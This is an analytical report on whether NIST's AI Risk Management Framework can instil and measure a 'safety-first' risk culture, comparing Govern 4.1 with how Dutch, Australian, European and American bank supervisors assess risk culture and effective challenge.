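# Can a voluntary framework instil and measure a safety-first risk culture?

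## What does the NIST framework mean by a "safety-first mindset"?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence and want to manage the harm it may do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, released it on 26 January 2023. NIST is not a regulator, and no law obliges the public at large to follow the framework. NIST says on its introductory web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it drafted the framework over eighteen months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

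NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, groups its recommendations under four "functions". "Map" covers working out what a system is for and whom it could hurt, "Measure" covers testing it, and "Manage" covers acting on the results. "Govern" applies across the other three and covers the organisation's policies, division of responsibility and culture. NIST divides Govern into six categories and nineteen items, most of which describe a state that an organisation should reach. Users may choose among the items, and NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". On 30 March 2023, NIST published the first complete version of a companion, the Playbook, which gives suggested actions for each item and questions that an organisation can answer in its records.

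### The wording of Govern 4

The fourth category is headed "Organizational teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk." Under Govern 4.1, organisations have policies and practices "to foster a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems, to minimise potential negative impacts. Under Govern 4.2, teams write down the risks and possible effects of the technology they work on and tell others about them. Under Govern 4.3, organisations have practices for testing systems, identifying incidents and sharing information.

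The heading refers to commitment, which is a state of mind, or at least a steady disposition to act in a certain way, among the people in an organisation. The items under it cover the organisation's policies, records and testing routines, most of which a visitor with access to its files could confirm. A company could satisfy all three items while its engineers privately regard the risk review as an obstacle to get round. A small laboratory whose staff argue about hazards every day would fall short on 4.1 and 4.2 if it had written nothing down.

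NIST does not define "safety-first mindset" in either the Govern text or the Playbook entry. It cannot quite mean that safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with another goal, as "safety first" ordinarily implies, because elsewhere in the Govern function it lets each organisation decide how much risk to bear. Govern 1.3 ties the amount of risk management to "the organization's risk tolerance", and NIST explains in the Playbook that leaders set this tolerance as the level and type of risk they will accept in pursuit of the organisation's mission. A firm with a high tolerance can therefore release a system with known hazards and still claim to follow the framework.

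A weaker reading, in which the mindset is a set of habits, fits both passages better. People with these habits look for what could go wrong from the start, question one another's decisions, and are open about any trade-off between safety and speed. Even so, the mindset is tested when caution causes delay, costs money or hurts someone's standing with colleagues, because at other times a careful team looks much like a careless team with good paperwork.

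### Five actions and five questions

In the Playbook, NIST suggests five actions under Govern 4.1, four of which are to establish policies. One policy would involve legal, compliance and risk staff in a project from the start of design. Another would guard against groupthink by using audits, separate lines of review or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) to promote challenge to design and release decisions. The other two would create incentives for a safety-first mindset and critical review, and build a "harm and risk prevention mindset" into every stage of a system's life. The remaining action is to establish protections for insiders who report serious problems, though the value of a company's promise to protect them depends partly on whistleblower law.

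NIST then lists five questions whose answers an organisation can document. Three concern whether records exist: how far the organisation has documented the system's development and testing, whether manuals for responding to incidents are available, and whether operators have a documented process for reporting incidents and near-misses. Another is speculative and concerns how disclosing a mismatch between claimed and actual performance might help users. The only question about conduct is whether information-sharing practices are "widely followed and transparent", so that teams can avoid repeating failed designs. Answering that question honestly would require observing what people do.

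None of the five covers what staff believe, whether anyone has raised an objection in the past year, what happened to those who did, or when the organisation last delayed a release for safety reasons. NIST's staff evidently knew of the difficulty, since their reading list for the item includes a 2020 article by Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull, "When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company ..."

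### The causal claim

A list like this is defensible because managers cannot order people to hold a belief, but they can directly change rules, reporting lines and pay. A framework for managers will therefore consist largely of such measures, and whether they suffice depends on their effects. NIST writes that after organizations put in place the structures, systems, processes and teams of the govern function, they "should benefit from a purpose-driven culture focused on risk understanding and management".

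The sentence is softened by "should", but it is still a causal hypothesis that a culture follows once structures are in place. NIST cites no study to support it at that point. In the same passage, NIST also names senior leadership as a cause, saying it "sets the tone" for risk management and therefore for the organisation's culture.

These two accounts lead to different predictions. If structures create a strong risk culture, two firms with the same policies should come to resemble each other, whoever runs them. If leaders create it, the same policies may accompany a strong risk culture in one firm and be ignored in the other, and adopting them may be little more than a sign of what the leaders already wanted. Leaders' influence also makes the easiest test of the hypothesis inconclusive. If a survey found that firms with good structures have good cultures, it would still be unclear whether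 the structures had produced the culture or careful people had set up the structures.

The hypothesis can fail at an earlier stage too, if policies never reach daily work, a gap that sociologists of organisations call decoupling.

### Culture, climate and the three levels

Testing the claim requires a definition of culture. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a widely used one in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). He described culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group learns while solving its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough for members to consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the right way to see and think about such problems.

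Schein distinguished three levels at which one can study an organisation:

- Artefacts are whatever an observer can see or hear. They include offices, organisation charts, written procedures and meetings, and also the way people behave in those meetings.
- Stated values (Schein wrote "espoused") are the principles that members give when someone asks them to explain themselves, such as "safety comes before the launch date".
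- Underlying assumptions are what members take so much for granted that they rarely put it into words, for instance that a person who delays a launch will not lead the next one.

Schein held that artefacts are easy to observe and hard to interpret. A weekly risk meeting is an artefact, and an observer can count such meetings without knowing whether the people present use them to settle anything or just sit through them. Stated values may or may not match conduct. Schein saw the assumptions as the ultimate source of what people do.

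Climate is narrower than culture and means what staff report, at a given time, about conditions at their workplace. Safety climate is what they report about how much safety counts there. Questionnaires measure climate, which is less deep-seated than culture and can change quickly, for example after an accident or a change of manager. Risk culture, which NIST mentions in the Playbook entry without defining, means the shared norms that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss, escalate and act on risk. Safety culture, the term used in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, is the same idea applied to the risk of accidents.

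The five suggested actions address two of Schein's levels of culture, artefacts and stated values. Each would do good only if the organisation's underlying assumptions, the third level, supported it.

| Action suggested under Govern 4.1 | Level it reaches directly | Assumption it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Include legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design | Artefact: a rule, and certain people in the room | Designers expect to gain from telling these colleagues about problems early |
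| Promote effective challenge through audits, red-teaming or lines of defence | Artefact: reviews, tests and reports | People expect a sound objection to change the decision |
| Create incentives for a safety-first mindset and critical review | Stated value, and an artefact if the criteria for pay and promotion change | Staff expect caution to help a career even when it delays a product |
| Protect whistleblowers | Artefact: a written guarantee | Staff expect that nobody will punish them for using it |
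| Build a harm-prevention mindset into the whole lifecycle | Stated value, and an artefact if the policy contains definite steps | People look for harm when no form prompts them to |

The right-hand column lists beliefs about how other people will react, which staff form by watching what happens to their colleagues. One example is the expectation that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, which researchers call psychological safety when a team shares it. A manager cannot create this expectation by signing a document, although a change may begin with one. The action on incentives comes closest to the level of assumptions, because colleagues see who gets a promotion or a bonus and draw conclusions. NIST does not specify what the incentive should be.

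Schein's view of how assumptions form fits poorly with NIST's hypothesis. He thought that people learn them mainly from what leaders attend to and measure, how they react in a crisis, where they put money, and whom they promote or dismiss. He regarded procedures, organisation charts and formal statements as secondary, because they can reinforce a culture when they agree with leaders' conduct but tend to be empty when they do not. If he was right, structures will produce a risk culture only to the extent that they change what leaders reward and how they take bad news. Schein drew heavily on case studies and his consulting work, so his account is a rival theory to NIST's but does not refute it.

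### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

Most of the practical content of the Playbook entry comes from banking. The three lines of defence divide risk work among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and those who audit both. In an AI company, the developers would form the first line, a risk or safety department the second, and internal auditors the third. NIST concedes that this may be impractical for smaller organisations, and offers effective challenge as another way for leaders to cultivate a strong risk culture. But in the list of actions, NIST presents the three lines as one way to achieve effective challenge, which leaves it unclear whether the two are alternatives or parts of the same arrangement.

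Effective challenge is critical review of a decision by knowledgeable, independent people who have the standing to change it. NIST describes these reviewers as experts "with the authority and stature to make such changes", which excludes much of what companies call review. An outside red-team, for example, may find a dangerous flaw but have no say in whether the release goes ahead. Its work is a valuable test, but it becomes effective challenge only if someone with the power to stop the release has to respond to the findings.

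One of NIST's sources is a document bankers call SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued together on 4 April 2011. It covers the risk that quantitative models, such as those banks use to underwrite loans or value their holdings, are wrong or are used for something they do not fit. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), makes effective challenge a guiding principle and defines it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes.

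According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), whether such challenge works depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers, and when pay practices and "corporate culture" support challenge. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and the support of higher management.

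A reviewer will fail if she lacks technical skill, the motive to look for faults, or the standing to make managers act on them. For example, a specialist might suspect that an AI system her company is about to release gives dangerous advice under certain conditions. Without technical skill, she cannot show that the fault is real. If her bonus depends on the release date, she has a reason not to look very hard. If she has the skill and the motive but no standing, the managers can ignore her warning and release the system on schedule.

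The agencies also advised banks to seek criticism from sources independent of the business line that uses the model. Questions from people who use a model in their own business can be useful, but these users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. Their challenge may also be weak if they regard change as expensive or difficult. The same reasoning applies to a product team that assesses the safety of its own product.

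In the 2011 guidance, the agencies counted a supportive culture among the things that make people willing to challenge, whereas NIST recommends effective challenge as a way to cultivate a culture. Each may strengthen the other in an organisation that already has some of both, but the advice is circular for an organisation that has neither, because challenge depends in part on the culture it is supposed to create. Such an organisation can start with the conditions that a board can simply decide on: who reports to whom, how reviewers earn their pay, and whether they may restrict the use of a model. These are structures, as NIST's hypothesis requires, but they are more specific than a policy that "promotes" challenge.

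### What replaced the bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a shorter text to replace the 2011 guidance that NIST cites. In Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC rescinded its own issue of the 2011 guidance and a handbook for examiners that NIST cites elsewhere in the Playbook.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, retains the concept of effective challenge. The agencies describe it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and "effect appropriate changes" throughout a model's life. Those experts need appropriate expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. Competence and influence are almost unchanged from the earlier guidance, but independence has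 replaced incentives.

The agencies left out most of their earlier account of why anyone would want to challenge a colleague's work. They no longer mention pay practices or culture, and they refer to incentives only in a remark about conflicts of interest between reporting lines. They also say that the quality of validation, the process of checking whether a model performs as expected, depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". In 2011 they said that validation should generally be done by staff who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the verdict. The new wording gives a bank more freedom to arrange its lines of defence. Where a bank uses internal auditors for this purpose, they still judge whether the practices are rigorous and effective.

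Another change relevant to Govern 4.1 is in how binding the bank guidance is. In 2011 the agencies wrote of "supervisory expectations" that banks had to meet. In SR 26-2 they state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote reserves their right to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. On paper, the bank guidance is now closer to the AI RMF, a statement of sound practice that an organisation may decline to follow. The difference is that a bank still has an examiner who can act if the outcome is bad enough.

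The other change is in scope. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), the kind of system that the leading AI developers sell, as "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. Other kinds of AI model remain covered.

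The OCC has since partly filled this gap. On 4 November 2026, its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the government's term, following an executive order of 29 September 2026, for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies chiefly to generative and agentic systems and lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among sixteen components for examiners to consider. However, the OCC has set no new requirements, and according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), it does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

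None of these documents was addressed to AI developers as such. They matter for Govern 4.1 because NIST took effective challenge from a setting where examiners could ask a bank who had challenged a model and what had changed as a result, and nobody has that role under the AI RMF.

### The revision under way

NIST is revising the framework, according to the online edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which also records an instruction in the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST does not appear to have published the new version by early November 2026. On 30 September it updated *Super intelligence* (2017), its topic page for the field, which still listed the framework under its old name. That name may change, because NIST says in *Information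 Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* that it is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications, as the September order directs.

The White House instruction applies most directly to Govern 3, whose heading concerns workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". The heading and three items of Govern 4 don't touch on any of the subjects that NIST has to remove, and neither does the Playbook entry for 4.1. In the entry for 4.2, NIST suggests that impact assessments include the perspectives of historically marginalised communities, and an editor might decide that the instruction covers this. NIST may also revise more than the White House asked.

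NIST is still working on risk culture. On 22 October 2026, its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft on managing the risks of information and communications technology across an enterprise, with sections updated to better reflect risk culture. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework. It will then have to decide what should replace SR 11-7 and whether to spell out the conditions about pay and independence that the Playbook entry omits.

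## How do bank supervisors assess risk culture?

Bank supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks operate safely and can make unsafe ones change. Until 2008 they mostly examined a bank's capital, its ability to meet withdrawals and its compliance with rules. After the financial crisis, some decided this was not enough, because banks that had met the rules still collapsed or needed rescue. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, concluded that supervision "on figures and facts no longer sufficed" (cover text of DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*).

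The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate policy, took up the subject a few years later. In the consultation draft of its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), it noted that many people blamed failures of risk culture for the crisis and for more recent scandals, such as the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. When it released the final text in April 2014, the FSB (2014) called weak risk culture "a root cause" of the crisis, arguing that it had led to compliance failures. That explains only part of what happened, since much of the lending and trading that ruined banks was legal. The FSB also made this judgement after the crisis, when anyone looking for complacent banks already knew which ones had failed.

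The final guidance has four indicators of a sound risk culture, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists by name. A trade-press report on the draft, *Management ‘tone’ holds key to risk culture*, gives the gist of each:

- Tone from the top: directors and senior managers behave in line with the bank's stated values, and keep watch over its culture.
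- Accountability: employees at all levels understand the bank's approach to risk and answer for what they do.
- Effective communication and challenge: people can put forward a range of views before a decision, and staff take a critical attitude.
- Incentives: the bank manages performance and careers in a way that encourages the behaviour it wants.

NIST covers challenge and incentives in its suggested actions for Govern 4.1, but the FSB was writing for officials who could question a bank's directors. The FSB offered these officials a basis for informed conversations with boards and left them to work out how to judge what they heard. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* classifies the methods that came later according to whether supervisors visit the bank and whether they examine its formal arrangements or its informal side. Dutch supervisors visit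 the bank and examine its informal side, which makes their method the most intensive. Australian supervisors have examined the informal side remotely, using a questionnaire.

### The Dutch examinations

DNB set up its programme in 2010 with four organisational psychologists, two change management specialists and two lawyers with banking experience. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) give the fullest independent account in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, based on interviews with 25 people, including DNB's examiners, senior bankers, and lawyers and consultants who advise banks.

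The examiners use a version of Schein's three levels, which they draw as an iceberg. Behaviour is above the water. Group dynamics, the way people deal with one another, are just below the surface, and "mindset", DNB's term for the deeply held beliefs and values that guide both, is at the bottom. Govern 4.1 also contains the word "mindset". DNB's staff treat mindset as something they must infer by questioning and watching people.

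DNB usually already has some concern about behaviour at a bank when it begins an examination, according to its *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), a review of its findings at 19 banks. The examiners and the colleagues who supervise the bank's finances read the bank's documents together, looking at its strategy, operational problems and governance. The examiners then pick one important decision, such as buying another firm or launching a product, and study how the board handled it. Asking who opposed a particular takeover and how the chief executive responded makes it harder for a board to give a vague answer than asking whether it welcomes dissent, since most boards will say that they do.

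Directors fill in a self-assessment of how they reached the decision, how openly they talked and how well people could express contrary opinions. The examiners also interview each director individually, which DNB considers the core of its method. DNB also surveys employees at all levels, who answer open questions and respond to statements such as "Leaders and managers behave according to the core values of the organization."

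Examiners sit in on a board meeting, usually late in the process, to see how the directors behave together. DNB accepts that one meeting cannot support a major conclusion, and uses the visit to check the impression it has formed by other means. Bankers disagreed about the visit's value when Conley and colleagues asked them. One recalled that the directors had agreed to be on their best behaviour but forgot the observers within five minutes. But a chief executive said his board settled its disagreements beforehand in case the supervisors mistook them for dysfunction, which suppressed the open debate that DNB regards as healthy.

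The examiners then look for patterns and try to explain them. A director who never objects may agree with the proposals, may not understand them, or may be afraid to object after seeing what happened to the last person who did, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. Because these explanations depend on judgement, the team has to defend its preliminary conclusions to DNB colleagues who took no part in the examination and to officials from the Dutch markets regulator. The team has another such session after it settles on its assessment.

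Finally, the examiners present their findings to the board, sometimes in painful detail. If they find serious risks that the directors refuse to recognise, DNB tells the board what it must do and expects it to act quickly. In less serious cases, the examiners question the directors' assumptions, point out blind spots and explain what change they expect. If they find little wrong, they only discuss the results. They return later to see what the bank has done.

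### Findings, effect and cost

By 2015 DNB had completed 54 examinations, 20 of them at banks and the rest at insurers, pension funds and trust offices. Recurring problems included a dominant chief executive with a docile board, and informal decision-making that had made the official structure obsolete. An inspector who relied on organisation charts and minutes could easily have missed both.

In its 2023 review, DNB described a bank where risk management was high on the agenda, but top managers gave close attention only to commercial successes and did not comment when staff turned business away because it was too risky. Employees inferred that commercial success mattered more than good risk management. Neither the bank's documents nor an interview with its leaders alone would have revealed the problem, because risk management was on the agenda and the managers may not have noticed the message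 they were sending.

DNB also reported progress since 2015. Boards prepared their decisions better and involved more people in them, and at several banks more employees saw their leaders as role models. At about half of the banks, however, risk and compliance departments were still not involved enough in decisions. These results come from the supervisor that ran the programme. It selected most of the banks because it had concerns about them, so the results cannot show how typical such problems are. Nor can they show how much of the improvement is due to the examinations, because public expectations of banks were rising in the same years.

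Conley and colleagues concluded that the programme's tangible effect "remains unproven". They interviewed people who had accepted an invitation, and aimed to collect views rather than measure results. Some of those views concerned sanctions. European supervisors must approve people for senior posts in banks as "fit and proper", and many bankers believed that a bad culture examination would hurt their chances of approval. DNB's staff said there was no direct connection. A lawyer who advised bank boards thought far less would have changed without that belief, even if it was mistaken.

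The method takes a lot of skilled labour. Finsia, an Australian professional association for people in finance, reported that a team of 13 experts had done about 100 assessments over eight years, roughly a dozen a year. The head of the team, Wijnand Nuijts, told Finsia that the method was not a cure-all and should be used alongside other supervisory measures. In *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of interviews from Starling Insights, Mirea Raaijmakers, a psychologist who helped to set up the programme, calls scaling it DNB's biggest challenge. DNB partly got round this with a lighter annual exercise to identify which institutions were at risk, though she would have liked to do more. She also thinks supervisors can hardly ever assess the informal side of an organisation from its policies and controls alone, which limits how much labour they could save by reviewing documents instead.

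### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017, the Australian government's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank of Australia, alleging that it had broken anti-money-laundering law, chiefly by failing to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time. The bank was the country's largest, with high profits and ample capital, but scandals over insurance claims and financial advice had already damaged its reputation. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, appointed three outsiders to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. This Prudential Inquiry published its final report in May 2018.

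The panel's central finding was that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank, especially to risks that do not first appear as a loss on a loan or a trade. The panel said the bank's operational risk framework "worked better on paper than in practice". The board had not pressed managers hard enough about emerging problems, and it was often unclear which executive was responsible for a risk. Staff were slow to report bad news to their superiors and to fix the problems they found. Committees valued collegiality and consensus, which made it awkward to insist on a decision. Until the lawsuit, poor risk outcomes had barely reduced senior managers' pay.

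A reviewer using only NIST's documentation questions for Govern 4.1 might have passed the bank, because it had policies, a reporting process and three lines of defence. But nobody at the bank felt responsible for acting on the reports. The panel already knew from a lawsuit where to look, and the failure had happened while APRA was supervising the bank. The inquiry therefore suggests that outsiders with full access can explain a failure afterwards, but it gives less reason to think they can foresee one.

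APRA raised the bank's capital requirement by A$1 billion and obtained a legally enforceable promise from the bank to carry out the panel's recommendations. It removed the last of the extra requirement in 2022, after the bank had worked through its plan. APRA also asked 36 other financial institutions to assess themselves against the panel's findings. Many began large programmes of change, but APRA's November 2022 article *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reported that employees still saw some of the same warning signs, such as confusion about who was responsible for which risk.

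### Asking every employee

That article presents the results of a survey that APRA developed partly because it could reach whole institutions at once. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* divides risk culture into ten dimensions, some about behaviour and some about formal arrangements. APRA wrote roughly thirty core statements for bank employees to agree or disagree with. It has published them all, and the table gives one for each dimension.

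| Dimension | A statement from the survey | What the employee is reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | "My direct manager 'walks the talk' on risk management." | A manager's conduct |
| Risk appetite and strategy | "In my part of the business, risk tolerances are aligned with our strategy." | An opinion of the unit's risk limits |
| Decision-making and challenge | "In this organisation, constructive challenge of decisions is encouraged." | A perceived norm |
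| Communication and escalation | "It is safe to speak up in my part of the business." | An expectation about others |
| Risk capabilities | "My part of the business has reliable systems that help us manage risks effectively." | An opinion of the tools |
| Risk governance and controls | "This organisation has effective processes for controlling risks." | An opinion of the whole organisation |
| Responsibility and accountability | "People in this organisation admit when they have made mistakes." | Colleagues' conduct |
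| Performance management and incentives | "There is recognition and reward for people who identify and manage risk effectively." | Consequences for others |
| Alignment with purpose and values | "In this organisation, our values promote good risk-based decision making." | An opinion of stated values |
| Risk culture assessment and board oversight | "I am aware of regular monitoring of our risk culture." | Awareness of a process |

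Employees can judge some of these statements from daily experience. For others, such as whether a bank with tens of thousands of staff has effective controls, most can offer only an impression. The statements about speaking up, mistakes and rewards come closest to the assumptions that Schein placed at the deepest level of culture.

APRA tested the survey in March and April 2021 on ten general insurers with about 11,600 employees, 62 per cent of whom replied. It included an attention check, a question that someone reading carefully will answer correctly and someone clicking at random probably will not. On average, one respondent in five failed it, and APRA discarded their answers. Between October and December 2021, APRA invited all roughly 165,500 employees of 18 banking institutions to take the survey. The failure rate fell to 6 per cent at the five largest and 7 per cent at the others. An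 attention check can catch careless respondents, but not those who give safe answers out of fear or a wish to flatter, because they have usually read the question.

To compare institutions, APRA calculates the share of respondents who agree or strongly agree with the statements under each dimension. It then ranks the institutions and tells each one whether it falls in the top quarter, the bottom quarter or between them. A bank can then learn, for example, that 70 per cent agreement about speaking up is poor compared with its peers, which it could not discover alone. Because the ranking is relative, some institutions will be in the bottom quarter even if all have improved. APRA also warned that institutions in the top quarter could still do better on every dimension.

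Executives were more positive than the staff below them, though both groups agreed that their bank encouraged staff to escalate risks promptly. Executives and employees who managed nobody differed by 8 per cent on whether it was safe to speak up and whether people admitted mistakes. Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Junior staff were also less convinced than executives that the bank encouraged constructive challenge.

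A small gap like this could arise because executives know about efforts that others do not see. But DNB found something similar. Roughly half of the banks in its 2023 review had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and its examiners found that critical dialogue was even rarer at those banks than elsewhere. Two regulators on different continents, using different methods, found leaders too confident, which is more persuasive than either result alone. This is a reason to doubt any assessment in which managers alone report on the culture they manage.

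For most of the banks, APRA saw "a clear correlation" between the survey results and its experience of supervising them. Low agreement often appeared in areas where its supervisors already knew of weaknesses. APRA published no figure for this correlation, and people who know a bank's problems may easily recognise them in a set of scores. The match also does not show how much the survey told APRA that it did not already know. Whether such scores are statistically sound or predict anything is a separate question. Only 42 per cent of those invited at the five largest banks replied, and employees who distrust management may have been the least likely to do so.

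Survey answers from risk staff are hard to interpret. In the pilot, legal, compliance and risk employees were among the most positive groups on all ten dimensions. At the banks, they were less positive than executives about resources. These results don't contradict each other, because the comparisons are different. But a high score from a risk department could mean either that controls work well or that the department thinks well of its own work. APRA states that the survey alone cannot determine an organisation's risk culture and that its supervisors weigh the answers alongside breach reports, other data and their own meetings with the institution.

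Including the insurers and pension funds surveyed later, the programme covered 61 institutions and more than 230,000 employees. In 2022 APRA had not decided when to repeat it. APRA's legal authority over risk culture does not depend on the survey, because its risk management standard, CPS 220, requires boards to form a view of their institution's risk culture and identify what should change. In April 2025 APRA raised the extra capital required of ANZ, another of the large banks, to A$1 billion, citing weaknesses in its management of non-financial risk and in its risk culture.

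### European and American policy in 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, adopted DNB's approach as part of its own supervision from 2014. In the draft of its *Guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB judged that banks had generally not made enough progress, and announced that it would scrutinise them more closely and escalate unresolved findings.

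On 26 June 2026 the ECB announced that it would replace the draft guide with a report confined to good practices, due in the first quarter of 2027 (ECB, 2026). In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, cited two reasons for the decision: more than 1,000 comments from the consultation and the European Banking Authority's parallel revision of governance guidelines (Elderson, 2026). RegAlert's *Governance regulation in European Union* dates the final version of those guidelines to 5 November 2026.

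The change is smaller than it looks, because the guide would not have been binding either. Elderson writes that a bank may comply fully with the law without adopting any of the practices in the guide, and that departing from a guide should not by itself prompt a supervisory response. Supervisors may still raise a concern about culture if they can connect it to the law and to a risk at that bank. Banks and supervisors have lost a text that set out what the ECB expected, which supervisors could have cited when they disagreed with a bank.

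American supervisors have never had an equivalent of the Dutch programme, though the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held conferences on bank culture for years. A judgement about culture could still affect the "Management" component of CAMELS, the system in which examiners rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. On 19 May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the banking agencies coordinate their examinations, proposed to concentrate the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile (FFIEC, 2026). Management would lose the "special consideration" it now receives in the overall rating (Orrick, *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system*, 2026). Comments are due by 17 August (Debevoise, *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings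 Mean*, 2026). Some people in the industry fear that the new ratings would leave banks less able to respond to unforeseen events, such as the sudden departure of a chief executive (Alix, *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, 2026).

In a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC (2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The rule governs formal warnings known as "matters requiring attention". Under the standard the agencies proposed in October 2025 and adopted with some modifications, an examiner may issue one only for a breach of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to. For anything less, the examiner can offer an observation, which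 the agencies may not treat as a warning. The OCC had already begun to review its outstanding warnings against a similar test, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve has also told its examiners to give procedural and documentation shortcomings less priority, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026).

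Under such a test, an American examiner could still have issued Commonwealth Bank a warning over its late reports, because they broke the law, but would have found it harder to pursue the complacency behind them. The bank eventually agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million, less than a tenth of its profit for the year, so an examiner might have struggled to show that its culture threatened its finances.

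After 2008, DNB decided that financial figures were not enough and began to look at how people behave. The American agencies have moved in the opposite direction and want examiners to focus less on policies and paperwork and more on financial condition. Their examiners may still notice that a bank's staff are afraid to report problems, but they have less power than before to make the bank do anything about it.

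### Is culture a supervisor's business?

Critics objected that judgements of culture would be subjective as soon as the FSB published its draft. Paradigm Risk Consulting, a London consultancy, argued in *To boldly supervise* (2014) that supervisors lacked the training and neutrality to judge culture, and opened the paper with a warning that uncritical people always find what they want. For example, a supervisor who expects to find a domineering chief executive may see one in any confident person.

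DNB has responded to this partly through its methods. It hires psychologists, combines several kinds of evidence and makes examiners defend their conclusions to colleagues who have no stake in them. These precautions reduce the risk that one examiner's prejudice will decide the matter, but they are less effective against a prejudice the whole team shares, since everyone involved comes from a financial supervisor. An early version of the programme also had a more objective, numerical metric, but staff abandoned it because they thought scoring would turn the examination into a box-ticking exercise.

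Some Dutch bankers objected on constitutional grounds. They argued that no law forbids a dominant chief executive, so a supervisor who presses a bank to curb one is in effect making a rule that no parliament has passed. DNB's formal position is that it has no model of a good culture and only reflects the board's behaviour back to it. From their interviews, Conley and colleagues found that DNB does have views, at least about what an unhealthy culture looks like. Raaijmakers accepts that supervisors need a clear legal basis, especially since, in her experience, the institutions that resist most have the worst problems. That may be true, but it is an uncomfortable argument for a supervisor to rely on, because any objection then counts as evidence against the bank that raised it.

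Other supervisors try to avoid the difficulty by talking less about culture. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, told Starling Insights that he is careful not to focus on culture too much, because the matter is ultimately about behaviour. An unnamed contributor to the same collection complains that lazy supervisors blame "culture" or "governance" when they cannot specify the fault. It is much easier to check and rebut a finding that the board approved three acquisitions without recording a question from the risk department than a finding that the board has a weak risk culture.

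The deeper disagreement is over whether such behaviour gives early warning of trouble. Elderson calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" that a bank is in difficulty. Opponents of the American rule made a similar claim about policies and procedures, but the OCC and its partner agency answered that the opponents had not demonstrated the link and that the claim did not fit the agencies' experience. Both sides cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and other lenders in March 2023. Many contributors to Starling Insights see that year's turmoil as proof that supervisors pay too little attention to culture, while the American agencies see the failures as a reason to concentrate on financial weaknesses. These failures cannot settle the disagreement, because the banks had both weak finances and managers who had let them become weak. Settling it would require comparing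 culture assessments made in advance with what later happened to each bank, and no supervisor discussed here has published such a record.

### What an adopter of Govern 4.1 can borrow

An AI company could use much of the Dutch procedure without a regulator. It could choose one release from the past year and have reviewers ask each person involved, separately, what worried them, whom they told and what changed. People who had no part in the release could then test the reviewers' conclusions. If the company surveyed its staff, it could use APRA's published survey statements and report executives' and engineers' answers separately, so that executives' optimism did not hide engineers' doubts.

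It could also read its existing records as an experienced supervisor does. A contributor to Starling Insights once saw a bank's risk committee tracking about 200 risks, all but three of them marked green. The contributor took this as a sign that nobody there told the board about a problem until the last minute. Under NIST's documentation questions, the list would have counted in the bank's favour.

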